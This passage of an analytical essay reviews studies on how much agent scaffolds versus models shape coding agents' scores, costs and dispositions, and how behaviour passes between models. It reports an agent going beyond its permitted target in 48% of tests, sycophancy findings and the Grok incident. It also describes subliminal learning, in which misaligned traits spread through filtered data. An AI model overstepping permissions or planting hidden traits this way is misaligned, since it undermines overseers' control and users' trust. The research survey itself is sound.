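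The narrow context window is an extreme case. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens by Liu and Han's count, which would leave fewer than 4,000 for the task. The control was also unusually weak, since commercial agents generally shorten or summarise a conversation before it overflows. Lewis ran each task once per version and used only compressed copies of open models. The experiment shows convincingly that a scaffold can make a large difference by removing an obstacle, but it is a poor guide to how much two products typically differ when both have removed it.

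Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, varied the parts of a scaffold separately while keeping its control loop fixed. They tested four models, three of them different sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, on two benchmarks. For each model, they tried five ways of managing a long conversation at four context window sizes, then removed either the planning tool or all of the specialised file and search tools, for a total of 176 settings.

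Managing the conversation helped most when the context window was small, as in Lewis's experiment, mainly by preventing overflow. The planning tool, which kept a written list of steps in front of the model, helped weaker models solve more tasks because they kept working long enough to attempt a solution. Stronger models solved about as many tasks as before but cost less to run, because they did less redundant checking afterwards. Specialised tools helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while the others did well with a shell alone.

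Later releases of a scaffold do not always beat earlier ones on the same model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. Each release was run twice on the same 50 tasks with the same Qwen model, for a total of 3,500 attempts. The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with a range of 23% to 39%. There was no significant upward or downward trend, and one of the earliest releases reached the maximum.

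The two runs of a release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. At that level of disagreement, chance alone would spread 35 equally good releases over roughly ten points, so the scaffold may account for only part of the 16-point range. With only 50 tasks, the experiment could also miss a slow improvement of a few points.

Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. One update came out a day after its predecessor, solved the same 26% of tasks and used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the model received tool output. Months of work on Qwen Code therefore changed the agent's behaviour, with longer sessions and more tool calls, but didn't make it measurably better at fixing bugs.

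A poor scaffold leaves more room for improvement. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes an automated procedure that repeatedly proposed edits to a scaffold for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and kept those that seemed to help. Over 13 rounds, the score on 48 development tasks rose from 0.156 to a peak of 0.305, although the same scaffold scored 0.269 when the researchers retested it with a larger context window. One accepted edit did nothing because it switched on a self-check whose prompt file did not exist.

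### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent difference between scaffolds on a leading model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

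| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers, makes a large difference in the Standard scaffold and almost none in the Provider Adapter. Astra's best score is 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, where the run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

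Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also done badly when its reasoning was discarded between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's gain to retaining its reasoning and compressing the conversation.

The technology news site TNW drew a stronger conclusion in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. But Astra scored 62.7% in that scaffold, so changing the model added 55 points and changing the scaffold added another 37. The second gain could not have been much larger, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

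Preserved reasoning may not belong to the scaffold. The model produces the reasoning, OpenAI's servers make it available in a form that outsiders can't read, and the scaffold only sends it back. A competitor could copy that last step in a few lines of code, but the code would do nothing for a model whose provider lacks the feature.

ARC-AGI-3 fits the same pattern as Lewis's experiment and OpenCode's unfinished responses. Results differ most between scaffolds when one of them deprives the model of something it needs, such as room to continue or access to its earlier reasoning. Liu and Han cite an especially clear case, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

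### The case for minimal scaffolds

If a scaffold's main job is to avoid hindering the model, a small one should do nearly as well as a large one. Barbaste and colleagues had only developers' self-reported scores to support this. Liu and Han's experiment is a much better test. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions are about twenty times as long as mini-SWE-agent's, but the two scaffolds' scores differed by only 0.2 points when averaged over four models on the larger task set. The 90% interval runs from 0.9 points in favour of mini-SWE-agent to 1.2 in favour of Claude Code.

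Large parts of Claude Code were also unnecessary on the hard tasks. In separate tests, Liu and Han removed its file-editing tools, removed its shell, and replaced the whole scaffold with a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 finished within one task of its usual score. It apparently used the shell to make up for the missing editing tools, and the editing tools to make up for the missing shell.

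ARC Prize favours minimal scaffolds because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard scaffold, deciding for itself what to write down. A related prediction is that better models will need less scaffolding. Fan and colleagues' comparison of three sizes of one model gives this some support, because as the model got larger, planning stopped affecting success and instead saved money.

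Astra is the main evidence against that prediction, because it is one of the strongest models available and still lost more than a third of its score when the scaffold discarded its reasoning. Small models can also do worse in a small scaffold, as Devstral-Small did in mini-SWE-agent. A minimal scaffold doesn't always use fewer steps or tokens either. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on a typical hard task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

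Still, the minimal-scaffold results seriously weaken premise 3 where ability is concerned. A model needs a control loop and some way to run commands, but every competing agent already has both. Companies could gain an advantage only by copying the parts that vary between products, and on these benchmarks most of those parts appear to add little to a capable model's performance. However, the benchmarks don't measure how well those parts serve other purposes, such as safety.

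### Costs, mistakes and habits

Two agents can solve the same number of tasks but behave quite differently. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive of Liu and Han's scaffolds cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

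Vats and Golev also found that each scaffold had characteristic ways of failing, which were the same for both models, and they attribute these to the scaffold. Zhao and colleagues classified 1,100 failed attempts from their 18 pairs and found that a model's most common mistakes in one scaffold were often not its most common in another. This is also evidence that scaffolds affect how agents fail, but it points more to the combination of model and scaffold. Their study covers more scaffolds and models, so it is more reliable.

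Other behaviour depends more on the model. Liu and Han compared which source files agents had edited by the end of a task, using Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between runs. Two runs of an unchanged agent scored 0.80, two runs with the same model in different scaffolds scored 0.79, and two runs with different models in the same scaffold scored 0.74. Changing the scaffold thus had no detectable effect on which files the agent edited.

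None of these experiments measured the habits that scaffold instructions address most directly. Paixão and colleagues point out that revising an agent's instructions can change how it uses tools, its coding style and whether it takes credit for its work, so naming the model alone does not identify the agent. Claude Code, for example, has a rule about naming Claude as co-author. A model would have little reason to add that exact line without being told to, and a product that copied the rule would probably acquire the habit in one step. The scaffold may account for nearly all the difference between agents in such arbitrary conventions, even if it accounts for almost none of the difference in tasks solved.

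### Refusals, honesty and caution

A scaffold can change an agent's capability without changing its disposition, or the reverse. Capability is whether the agent can complete a task, and disposition is what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, admits a mistake or asks before doing something irreversible.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest of the recent experiments on disposition. Six leading models answered questions that test for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold, ReAct, had the model alternate between reasoning and action. Another passed the question among several model sessions. The third, map-reduce, divided the question among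 separate sessions and combined their answers.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average share of safe answers by only 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, but part of that drop came from a change in question format, not from the models becoming less cautious. When the scaffold divided up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the models answered it as an open-ended question. Gringras found that changing the question format and its scoring method shifts measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on some tests, even with the same scaffold.

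The average also hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. Testing this scaffold on one of these models would therefore mislead a developer about its effect on the other.

Gringras reports that scaffold type explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Even 0.5% can reflect a substantial effect, because it is a share of the variation among single answers, which is very large. If models answer safely three-quarters of the time, a drop of 7.3 percentage points in one of four conditions would account for only about 0.5% of that variation, but would mean roughly one additional unsafe answer in every 14 in that condition.

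There are other reasons not to generalise from the small average effects. The experiment used generic scaffolds and did not compare the detailed rules about permission and honesty that commercial products contain. The models also answered questions instead of acting on files or accounts. Claude Opus 4.6 was both a test subject and the main tool for building the experiment, which is why Gringras calls for an independent replication.

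Some work that Gringras cites suggests larger effects. Yin and colleagues found that an agent's architecture affected safety more than its model did across 750 tasks in simulated physical environments. Rosser and Foerster used an evolutionary search to design multi-agent scaffolds for safety and reported a 79.4% improvement. A scaffold designed to change a disposition can evidently change it more than a scaffold designed for another purpose.

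Models also differ in disposition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran the test itself on a product it was launching, and the results don't show how either model would behave in other scaffolds.

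There is little evidence on how much of an agent's disposition comes from its scaffold. A direct test would pair several models with the actual instructions of several products and count how often each pair refuses, reports its own failures or asks before deleting. The closest thing to a natural experiment is an incident in July 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In a statement a few days later, xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had been active for 16 hours. The company singled out instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. It then removed the outdated code.

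If that account is right, a few lines of scaffold text drastically changed a model's behaviour without retraining. But the account comes from xAI, which had an interest in showing that its model was not at fault. The incident also involved only one model, so we can't tell whether another would have responded to the same lines in the same way.

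## Whether a copied part keeps its effect in a new system

A competitor can copy part of a scaffold word for word and gain nothing from it. Premise 4 is that copied parts keep their effects in the systems that receive them. What this requires depends on the part. A copied instruction needs no supporting code, but the recipient's model has to respond to it as the original model did. A copied tool definition has the same requirement and also needs code that performs the action. Copied code does the same thing whichever model is running, as long as the new scaffold has the files and functions it relies on, but it helps only if the new agent had the problem the code solves.

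Measuring an effect takes two scores, one with the part and one without. If S(m, h) is the score of model m in scaffold h, the effect of a part p is

E(p) = S(m, h + p) − S(m, h)

The share of a part's effect that survives copying is E(p) in the recipient divided by E(p) in the source. Calculating it requires the starting score as well as the final one, as *AEGIS* (2025) shows. *AEGIS* automatically tuned a prompt for detecting prompt injection on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, raising the share of attacks caught from 8% with the first version to 84% with the last. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last version caught 98%, but the first had already caught 62%, so the gain was 36 points, about half of the original 76 (although it could not have been more than 38). On GPT-4.1-nano, a model from the same company as the source, the rate rose only from 1% to 15%.

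### Written advice and working code

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, compared two ways of passing a strategy from strong agents to weaker ones. They gave six agents 80 short problems in each of four deliberately strange programming languages. The languages included Brainfuck, whose programs are long strings of punctuation marks that move a pointer and change numbers in memory, and Befunge-98, whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid. An agent could test its code locally without limit and had three attempts to pass six hidden tests.

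The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge code rather than writing it directly. When the researchers prohibited this, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 29 instead of 79.

The researchers then gave the strategy to three weaker agents in two forms. The written form added instructions to the system prompt to write a generator, build reusable pieces, test them locally, and regenerate faulty components instead of patching the output. The other form added a small library of working Python code, taken mostly from Opus's sessions, with routines for memory allocation, decimal arithmetic and number printing, plus a Befunge simulator. Neither form contained solved problems or test answers. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

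| Agent | Language | No help | Written strategy | Strategy and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |

The written strategy never raised the number of problems solved by more than four, while the library raised it by about 50 in three of the six cases. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus in Brainfuck and beat Opus's 64 in Befunge. Most of the library came from an Anthropic model in Claude Code, but it also worked for GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model running in a competing scaffold, Codex. Haiku could not use the library even when given it. Because the strategy alone helped so little, Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini mainly lacked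 the ability to build the library themselves.

This is strong evidence that working code can carry an ability from one agent to another, but weaker evidence that copied prompts lose their effects. The researchers wrote the advice by summarising what Opus had done, so it had never been part of a successful agent's prompt and had no proven effect to lose. The advice was also very difficult to carry out. A simple rule, such as the one about crediting Claude as co-author, should transfer much more easily. The library is more like a skill with scripts than permission code or a control loop, because the model decides when to use it.

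### Moving a whole scaffold to other models

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested parts that had already worked in one system. They began with a scaffold whose only tool ran shell commands, and had GPT-5.4 improve it over ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempted all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line problems, at least twice. A second GPT-5.4 session read the records and reported why attempts had failed or succeeded. A third session edited the scaffold, whose prompt, tools, memory and other components were in separate files. This session also had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. In the next round, the predictions were checked and edits that hadn't worked were reversed.

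The agent's score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. The researchers then ran other models in the finished scaffold without changing it.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning (source) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |

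Models from three other companies gained between 70% and 138% as much as the original model. GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points at both medium and extra-high reasoning, less than a third of its gain at the high setting. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to time and step limits that the procedure had fitted to the high setting. Copied limits like these can therefore affect the gain as much as switching to another company's model.

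However, the other models faced the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits, so some of their gains may have come from knowledge of those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved scaffold used 12% fewer tokens than the original but solved only two more of the 500 problems (75.6% against 75.2%). *TransHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold from another automated method improved on the tasks used to develop it but lost performance on a new benchmark.

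In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks for developing a scaffold separate from those for testing it. They took ten scaffolds that various methods had evolved for a small model and ran them with two much larger models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The average gain was close to zero, and with DeepSeek, eight of the ten scored below the starting scaffold. One of the ten, from Lin and colleagues' method, lowered Qwen's score from 13.9% to 12.0% and DeepSeek's from 28.1% to 24.4%. But it had raised the small model's score by only 0.6 points, so there was hardly any effect to transfer.

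The main exception raised Qwen's score from 13.9% to 21.0%. In the starting scaffold, Qwen edited files with long shell commands, and a misplaced quotation mark could ruin the whole edit. The new scaffold included an editing tool that bypassed the shell. All eight tasks that Qwen newly solved had failed earlier because of quotation marks. By contrast, a scaffold with corrections for the small model's own habits did not transfer. On Terminal-Bench, where the agent's setup did not cause the quoting problem, no scaffold produced a similar gain.

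A copied part evidently keeps its effect when the recipient has the problem the part originally solved. This would also explain why Lin and colleagues' scaffold did so well with other models, since they compared it with a bare shell, which left many problems unsolved. Established products have already solved most of these problems and should gain less from copying.

The gains also varied widely in other experiments. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex helped all six other models, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 23.3 for GLM-5, but the test set had only 18 tasks. In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash helped three other models on both coding and office tasks, but the strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.8, gained only 2.6 and 1.1 points respectively.

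Such tests date back at least to *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), in which GPT-4 wrote the code for new agents that then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers moved the three best agents to other models and tested them on small grid puzzles. One solved 12.7% with GPT-3.5, 9.7% with Claude Haiku, 37.0% with GPT-4 and 48.3% with Claude Sonnet, each time beating all the hand-designed agents. The agent that did best on GPT-3.5, with 13.7%, fell slightly behind the best hand-designed agent on both Claude models, although the paper claims that the discovered agents consistently beat the hand-designed ones. The ranking of designs on one model was an unreliable guide to their ranking on another.

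Competitors can also revise what they copy. One of Wang and colleagues' transferred scaffolds scored 24.7% with DeepSeek, below the starting scaffold. After one round of editing for the new model, it scored 33.3%, though most others gained much less. When a borrowed part becomes useful only after revision, the developers who revised it deserve some of the credit for the resulting behaviour.

### Which components produced the gain

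Lin and colleagues also put one component at a time from the evolved scaffold into the starting one. One of these components was middleware, code that runs at set points in the control loop, and it forced a final check before the agent could finish.

| Component added to the starting scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% |
| Middleware | 71.9% |
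| System prompt | 67.4% |
| All of them | 77.0% |

Lin and colleagues infer that the factual structure of a scaffold transfers across tasks and models, while strategy written as prose doesn't. Barbaste and colleagues cite the ablation to support their own emphasis on tools, middleware and memory. The ablation seems consistent with the library experiment, in which code also outperformed advice.

The data don't fully support this inference. The most useful component, long-term memory, added twelve written lessons about situations such as a task with a performance target. The model reads these lessons as text, just as it reads a system prompt, but they are more specific than the prompt's 79 lines of general discipline. The prompt's loss of 2.3 points is only two tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance. The researchers tested the separate components only on the model and tasks for which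 the scaffold had evolved, so the ablation can't show which components produced the gains on other models.

Lin and colleagues found that scaffold components affect one another. Memory, tools and middleware separately produced gains of 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, a total of 11.1, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the complete scaffold 53.3%. They say the memory, the middleware and the prompt all pushed the agent to check its work at the end, so together they wasted turns on repeated checks. A competing system that already had a thorough final check would probably gain less from copying another one, and might even perform worse.

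### Prompts tuned to one model

Prompts copied by themselves have had mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers tuned a system prompt for each of eleven models and tried it on the others. The task was to judge whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, and about 90% of answers stayed the same. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found more benefit on chess puzzles, where copied prompts improved the average result in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. The prompt for the model Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models, but the one for Flash Lite, which had given its own model the largest gain, harmed five.

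The size of a prompt's effect on its source is therefore a poor guide to its effect elsewhere. A model also does not always do best with its own prompt. In *PMPO* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B solved 80% of navigation problems with the prompt tuned for it and 86% with one tuned for a larger Qwen model, although the paper claims that models always do best with their own prompts. *PMPO* also found that prompts from large models often did badly on smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller models handled complex instructions poorly.

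A copied prompt often keeps only part of its effect on a new model. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) describes prompts that make a model's creative writing more varied. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, prompts copied from two other models produced 64% to 67% of the diversity gain and 79% to 83% of the novelty gain that the model's own prompts did. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that gains were usually smaller on a new model, and in a few cases the copied prompt did worse than the untuned one.

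Even a small change of settings can alter whether a copied prompt works on a new model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as possible without making them fail on one model, then tried them on others. Prompts shortened on Qwen-2.5-32B were the least portable when models always gave their most likely answer, but they worked on every model when the settings allowed some randomness.

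All of these prompts came from procedures that search for the wording that works best with one model. The prompts in commercial agents may be less closely fitted to a model and so more portable, but they are also far longer and contain rules on many subjects. None of the experiments copied an instruction, such as one to ask permission, from one commercial agent into another and measured whether the second agent began to follow it.

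Companies seem to doubt that one scaffold suits every model. OpenCode has nine base prompts for different model families. Cursor adjusts its instructions and tools when it adds a model, and tests them on its own set of tasks. In a later account of its scaffold, Cursor explained that it also records tool errors separately for each model, because models make different mistakes. In *Core cursor tools list available to different models HIGHLY inconsistent*, a user who wanted to mention particular tools in his project instructions complained that some were available only to certain models. He thought this was a bug, but it may well have been deliberate.

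### Models trained with their maker's tools

Cursor says it makes these adjustments because models may favour instructions and tools similar to those in their training. This matters especially for tool definitions, since the model has to produce a call in exactly the right format.

OpenCode originally had the model edit files by quoting the old text and supplying the new text. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that performance dropped noticeably when users ran GPT-5 models this way. OpenCode's developers gave those models a separate tool, apply_patch, which uses the format OpenAI's Codex models learned, and kept text replacement for Claude and other models. If a competitor copied only one of these tools, the tool's usefulness would depend on which company's model the competitor ran.

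The programmer Armin Ronacher noticed a related problem in Pi, where newer Claude models mishandled the editing tool but older ones had not. Pi's tool accepts a nested list of edits, while Claude Code's takes a file path, the old text and the new text. His strongest hypothesis is that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very similar, so they learn both its formats and which mistakes it tolerates. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. In his runs, the errors disappeared when he forced the model's calls to follow the tool's format strictly.

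*CoTrace* (2026) trained a model and improved its scaffold together. It tested three versions of the weights on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of programming problems, and all three did better in their own scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. The gap was largest for a version trained on example sessions, which solved 35.0% in its own scaffold and 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, it finished 155 problems without proposing any change to the code, compared with 64 in its own scaffold. The weights were identical, so the scaffold caused the difference. Showing that joint training caused it would also require testing an unrelated model in both scaffolds, because *CoTrace*'s scaffold might be better for any model.

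If companies do train models on their own tools, developers whose product runs Claude have a reason to imitate Claude Code's tool formats, as OpenHands did with the delegation tool, since Claude may already have learned to use them. Developers have less reason to do so if their product runs another company's model, which would lack that training. The original effect would then have come partly from the tool definition and partly from the model's weights.

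### Instructions that contradict each other

A pasted instruction also has to work alongside those already in the recipient's prompt. *Arbiter* documents contradictions even in prompts written by a single company. In Claude Code 2.1.50, the general instructions required the model to always use a to-do tool called TodoWrite, but the instructions for saving changes to a project's history prohibited it. A model saving changes has to break one of these rules, and nothing alerts the user or the developer. Gemini CLI's prompt required a one-sentence explanation before each tool call but also limited output to fewer than three lines, so the model can't follow both rules in a task with many calls.

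Copying could easily create similar conflicts, because whoever wrote the borrowed rule has never seen the recipient's prompt. Suppose a developer copies the instruction to always use TodoWrite but leaves out the exception for saving changes. If the recipient's instructions already forbid to-do lists when saving changes, the conflict will reappear. If the recipient has no tool called TodoWrite, the instruction is useless or may cause failed calls.

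Parts that work properly alone can also conflict with each other. Gemini CLI has a tool for remembering a user's preferences and a separate prompt for summarising long conversations. *Arbiter* argues that the summary loses saved preferences because its required format has no place for them. Whether a competitor that copied the memory tool would have the same problem depends on how its own scaffold shortens conversations.

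*Arbiter* relies on reading prompts and did not test how agents behaved. One person labelled the 21 conflicts and overlaps it reports in Claude Code. Language models produced the other 152 findings, across three products, and according to a correction published in October 2026, nobody recorded a human check of each one. *Arbiter* does cite a study that ran agents, by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which machine-written instruction files for software projects reduced agents' success and raised costs by 20% to 23%.

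Such harm is hard to foresee. When GPT-5.4 edited Lin and colleagues' scaffold, it predicted about half of the tasks its changes would fix but only 11% of those they would break. A developer who reads a competitor's instruction may likewise understand its purpose without foreseeing what it will disrupt.

### Do parts with many dependencies transfer worse?

The complexity hypothesis would suggest that parts with many connections to the rest of a scaffold are less likely to work elsewhere. Some results fit this. The editing tool that helped Qwen needed little more than file access, while the system prompt that failed on its own contained rules that, according to Lin and colleagues, the model could follow only with the other components present. *Harmony Harness* (2026) separated a scaffold's general parts from those written for one benchmark. Moving only the general parts to another benchmark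 raised the score there from 46.7 to 70.0, while a scaffold developed without this separation lowered it to 36.7.

*HarnessNet* (2026) suggests that dependencies matter less when the parts stay together. Its scaffold of four connected agents, developed with one small model, reached similar test results with each of two replacement models, one from a different family. Forking a scaffold may have an advantage over copying single parts for the same reason.

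These experiments changed the model or the tasks. A test that moves a part to another scaffold and keeps the model the same is more relevant to copying between products. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *MUSE-Autoskill*. They moved skills written by one agent into Hermes unchanged, with GPT-5.5 as the model in both agents. Hermes solved 51.9% of tasks with these skills and 48.0% with skills written by people. Human-written skills had raised the scores of all four agents in the study by 11 to 14 points, so Hermes must have solved about 34% to 37% without any skills. Skills can evidently keep a large effect in a different scaffold, but their format is designed to make them portable, and the researchers didn't compare them with parts that have more dependencies.

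No published experiment appears to have tested the hypothesis directly. Researchers could take a few dozen parts from several scaffolds, count the tools, files and other instructions each relies on, and measure E(p) before and after moving them to new scaffolds with the same model. They would need to analyse code and instructions separately, because code that calls a missing function usually stops with an error, which developers will fix before release, whereas an instruction that refers to a missing tool can remain in a prompt unnoticed. Most copied code in finished products therefore already has the dependencies it needs, so studying only those products would understate how much of an obstacle dependencies are.

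## What passes from one model to the next

Premise 5 is that models transmit behaviour less than scaffolds do. But developers have at least four ways to pass behaviour from one model to another, and recent experiments show that one of them, distillation, can pass on more than the developer intends. The role of models is easy to underrate because a habit stored in a model's weights can't be read directly, as a rule in a prompt can.

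### Four channels

The most direct way is to continue training an existing model, which is known as fine-tuning. A developer copies the weights file, shows the model new examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time, so that the desired answers become more likely. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W₀, the corrected table is

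W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width (the rank), and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but at rank 8, B and A together contain only 64,000.

Most of the original model's abilities can survive fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model to give it a new habit. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the fine-tuned model scored 2.7 points lower than the original, the same, and 2.8 points higher.

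In distillation, a developer sends many requests to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar answers. A developer with full access to the teacher can also use the probabilities it gave to each possible next word, which contain more information than just the word it produced. Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a company can distil a competitor's model.

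Developers can also train a new model from random weights but reuse an older model's training data, grading rules and code. If the example conversations in that data always show an assistant asking before it deletes files, every model trained on them will probably tend to ask too.

Finally, a new model can learn from text that other models wrote, even if nobody meant to imitate them, because people publish such text on the web and developers collect web pages for training. Models also affect training data they didn't write. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that models now filter pre-training text, label preferred answers and judge outputs.

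### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A student model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained another copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. Then they asked this student for its favourite animal.

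According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models based on GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A student of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. Transmission mainly occurred when teacher and student were the same model.

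van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. The effect was clear in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. It also varied by trait. After learning from the numbers of a teacher that favoured Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students of teachers that loved dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Students in the animal tests also became worse at answering at all, with only about half of Qwen's responses naming a single animal as asked.

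Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transmission under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, then trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning passed on the preference with one standard procedure for updating the weights but not with another. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, but it depends so heavily on training settings that these experiments can't show how common it is in commercial training.

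Whether an inherited trait appears can also depend on the scaffold. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves, using a short system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. With no system prompt the figure was 13.0%, and with Qwen's usual prompt it was 0.9%, below the untrained model's 8.9%. The preference was in the weights, but the same weights in a different product might never have shown it.

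Transmission between different families of models is harder to interpret. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing on positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues cite later work suggesting that this text contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and models could often detect. The student models may simply have learned from these traces. With number lists, Feng and colleagues found weak transmission between different models, so how closely the models are related matters, as it does for gene transfer between bacteria.

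A teacher can even pass on a preference by choosing among texts that it didn't write. Feng and colleagues tested a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from a collection of requests, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. For each request p, the researchers calculate how much a system prompt s pushes the teacher towards the preferred answer:

w = [log π(r⁺|p,s) − log π(r⁻|p,s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

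Here π is the probability the teacher gives to an answer. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the system prompt and eight times as likely with it, then w = log 8 − log 2 = log 4. The researchers keep the items with the highest w, and a student trained on them can acquire the preference that the system prompt expresses. A company that uses a model to filter its data could have the same effect by accident.

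### Skills and habits

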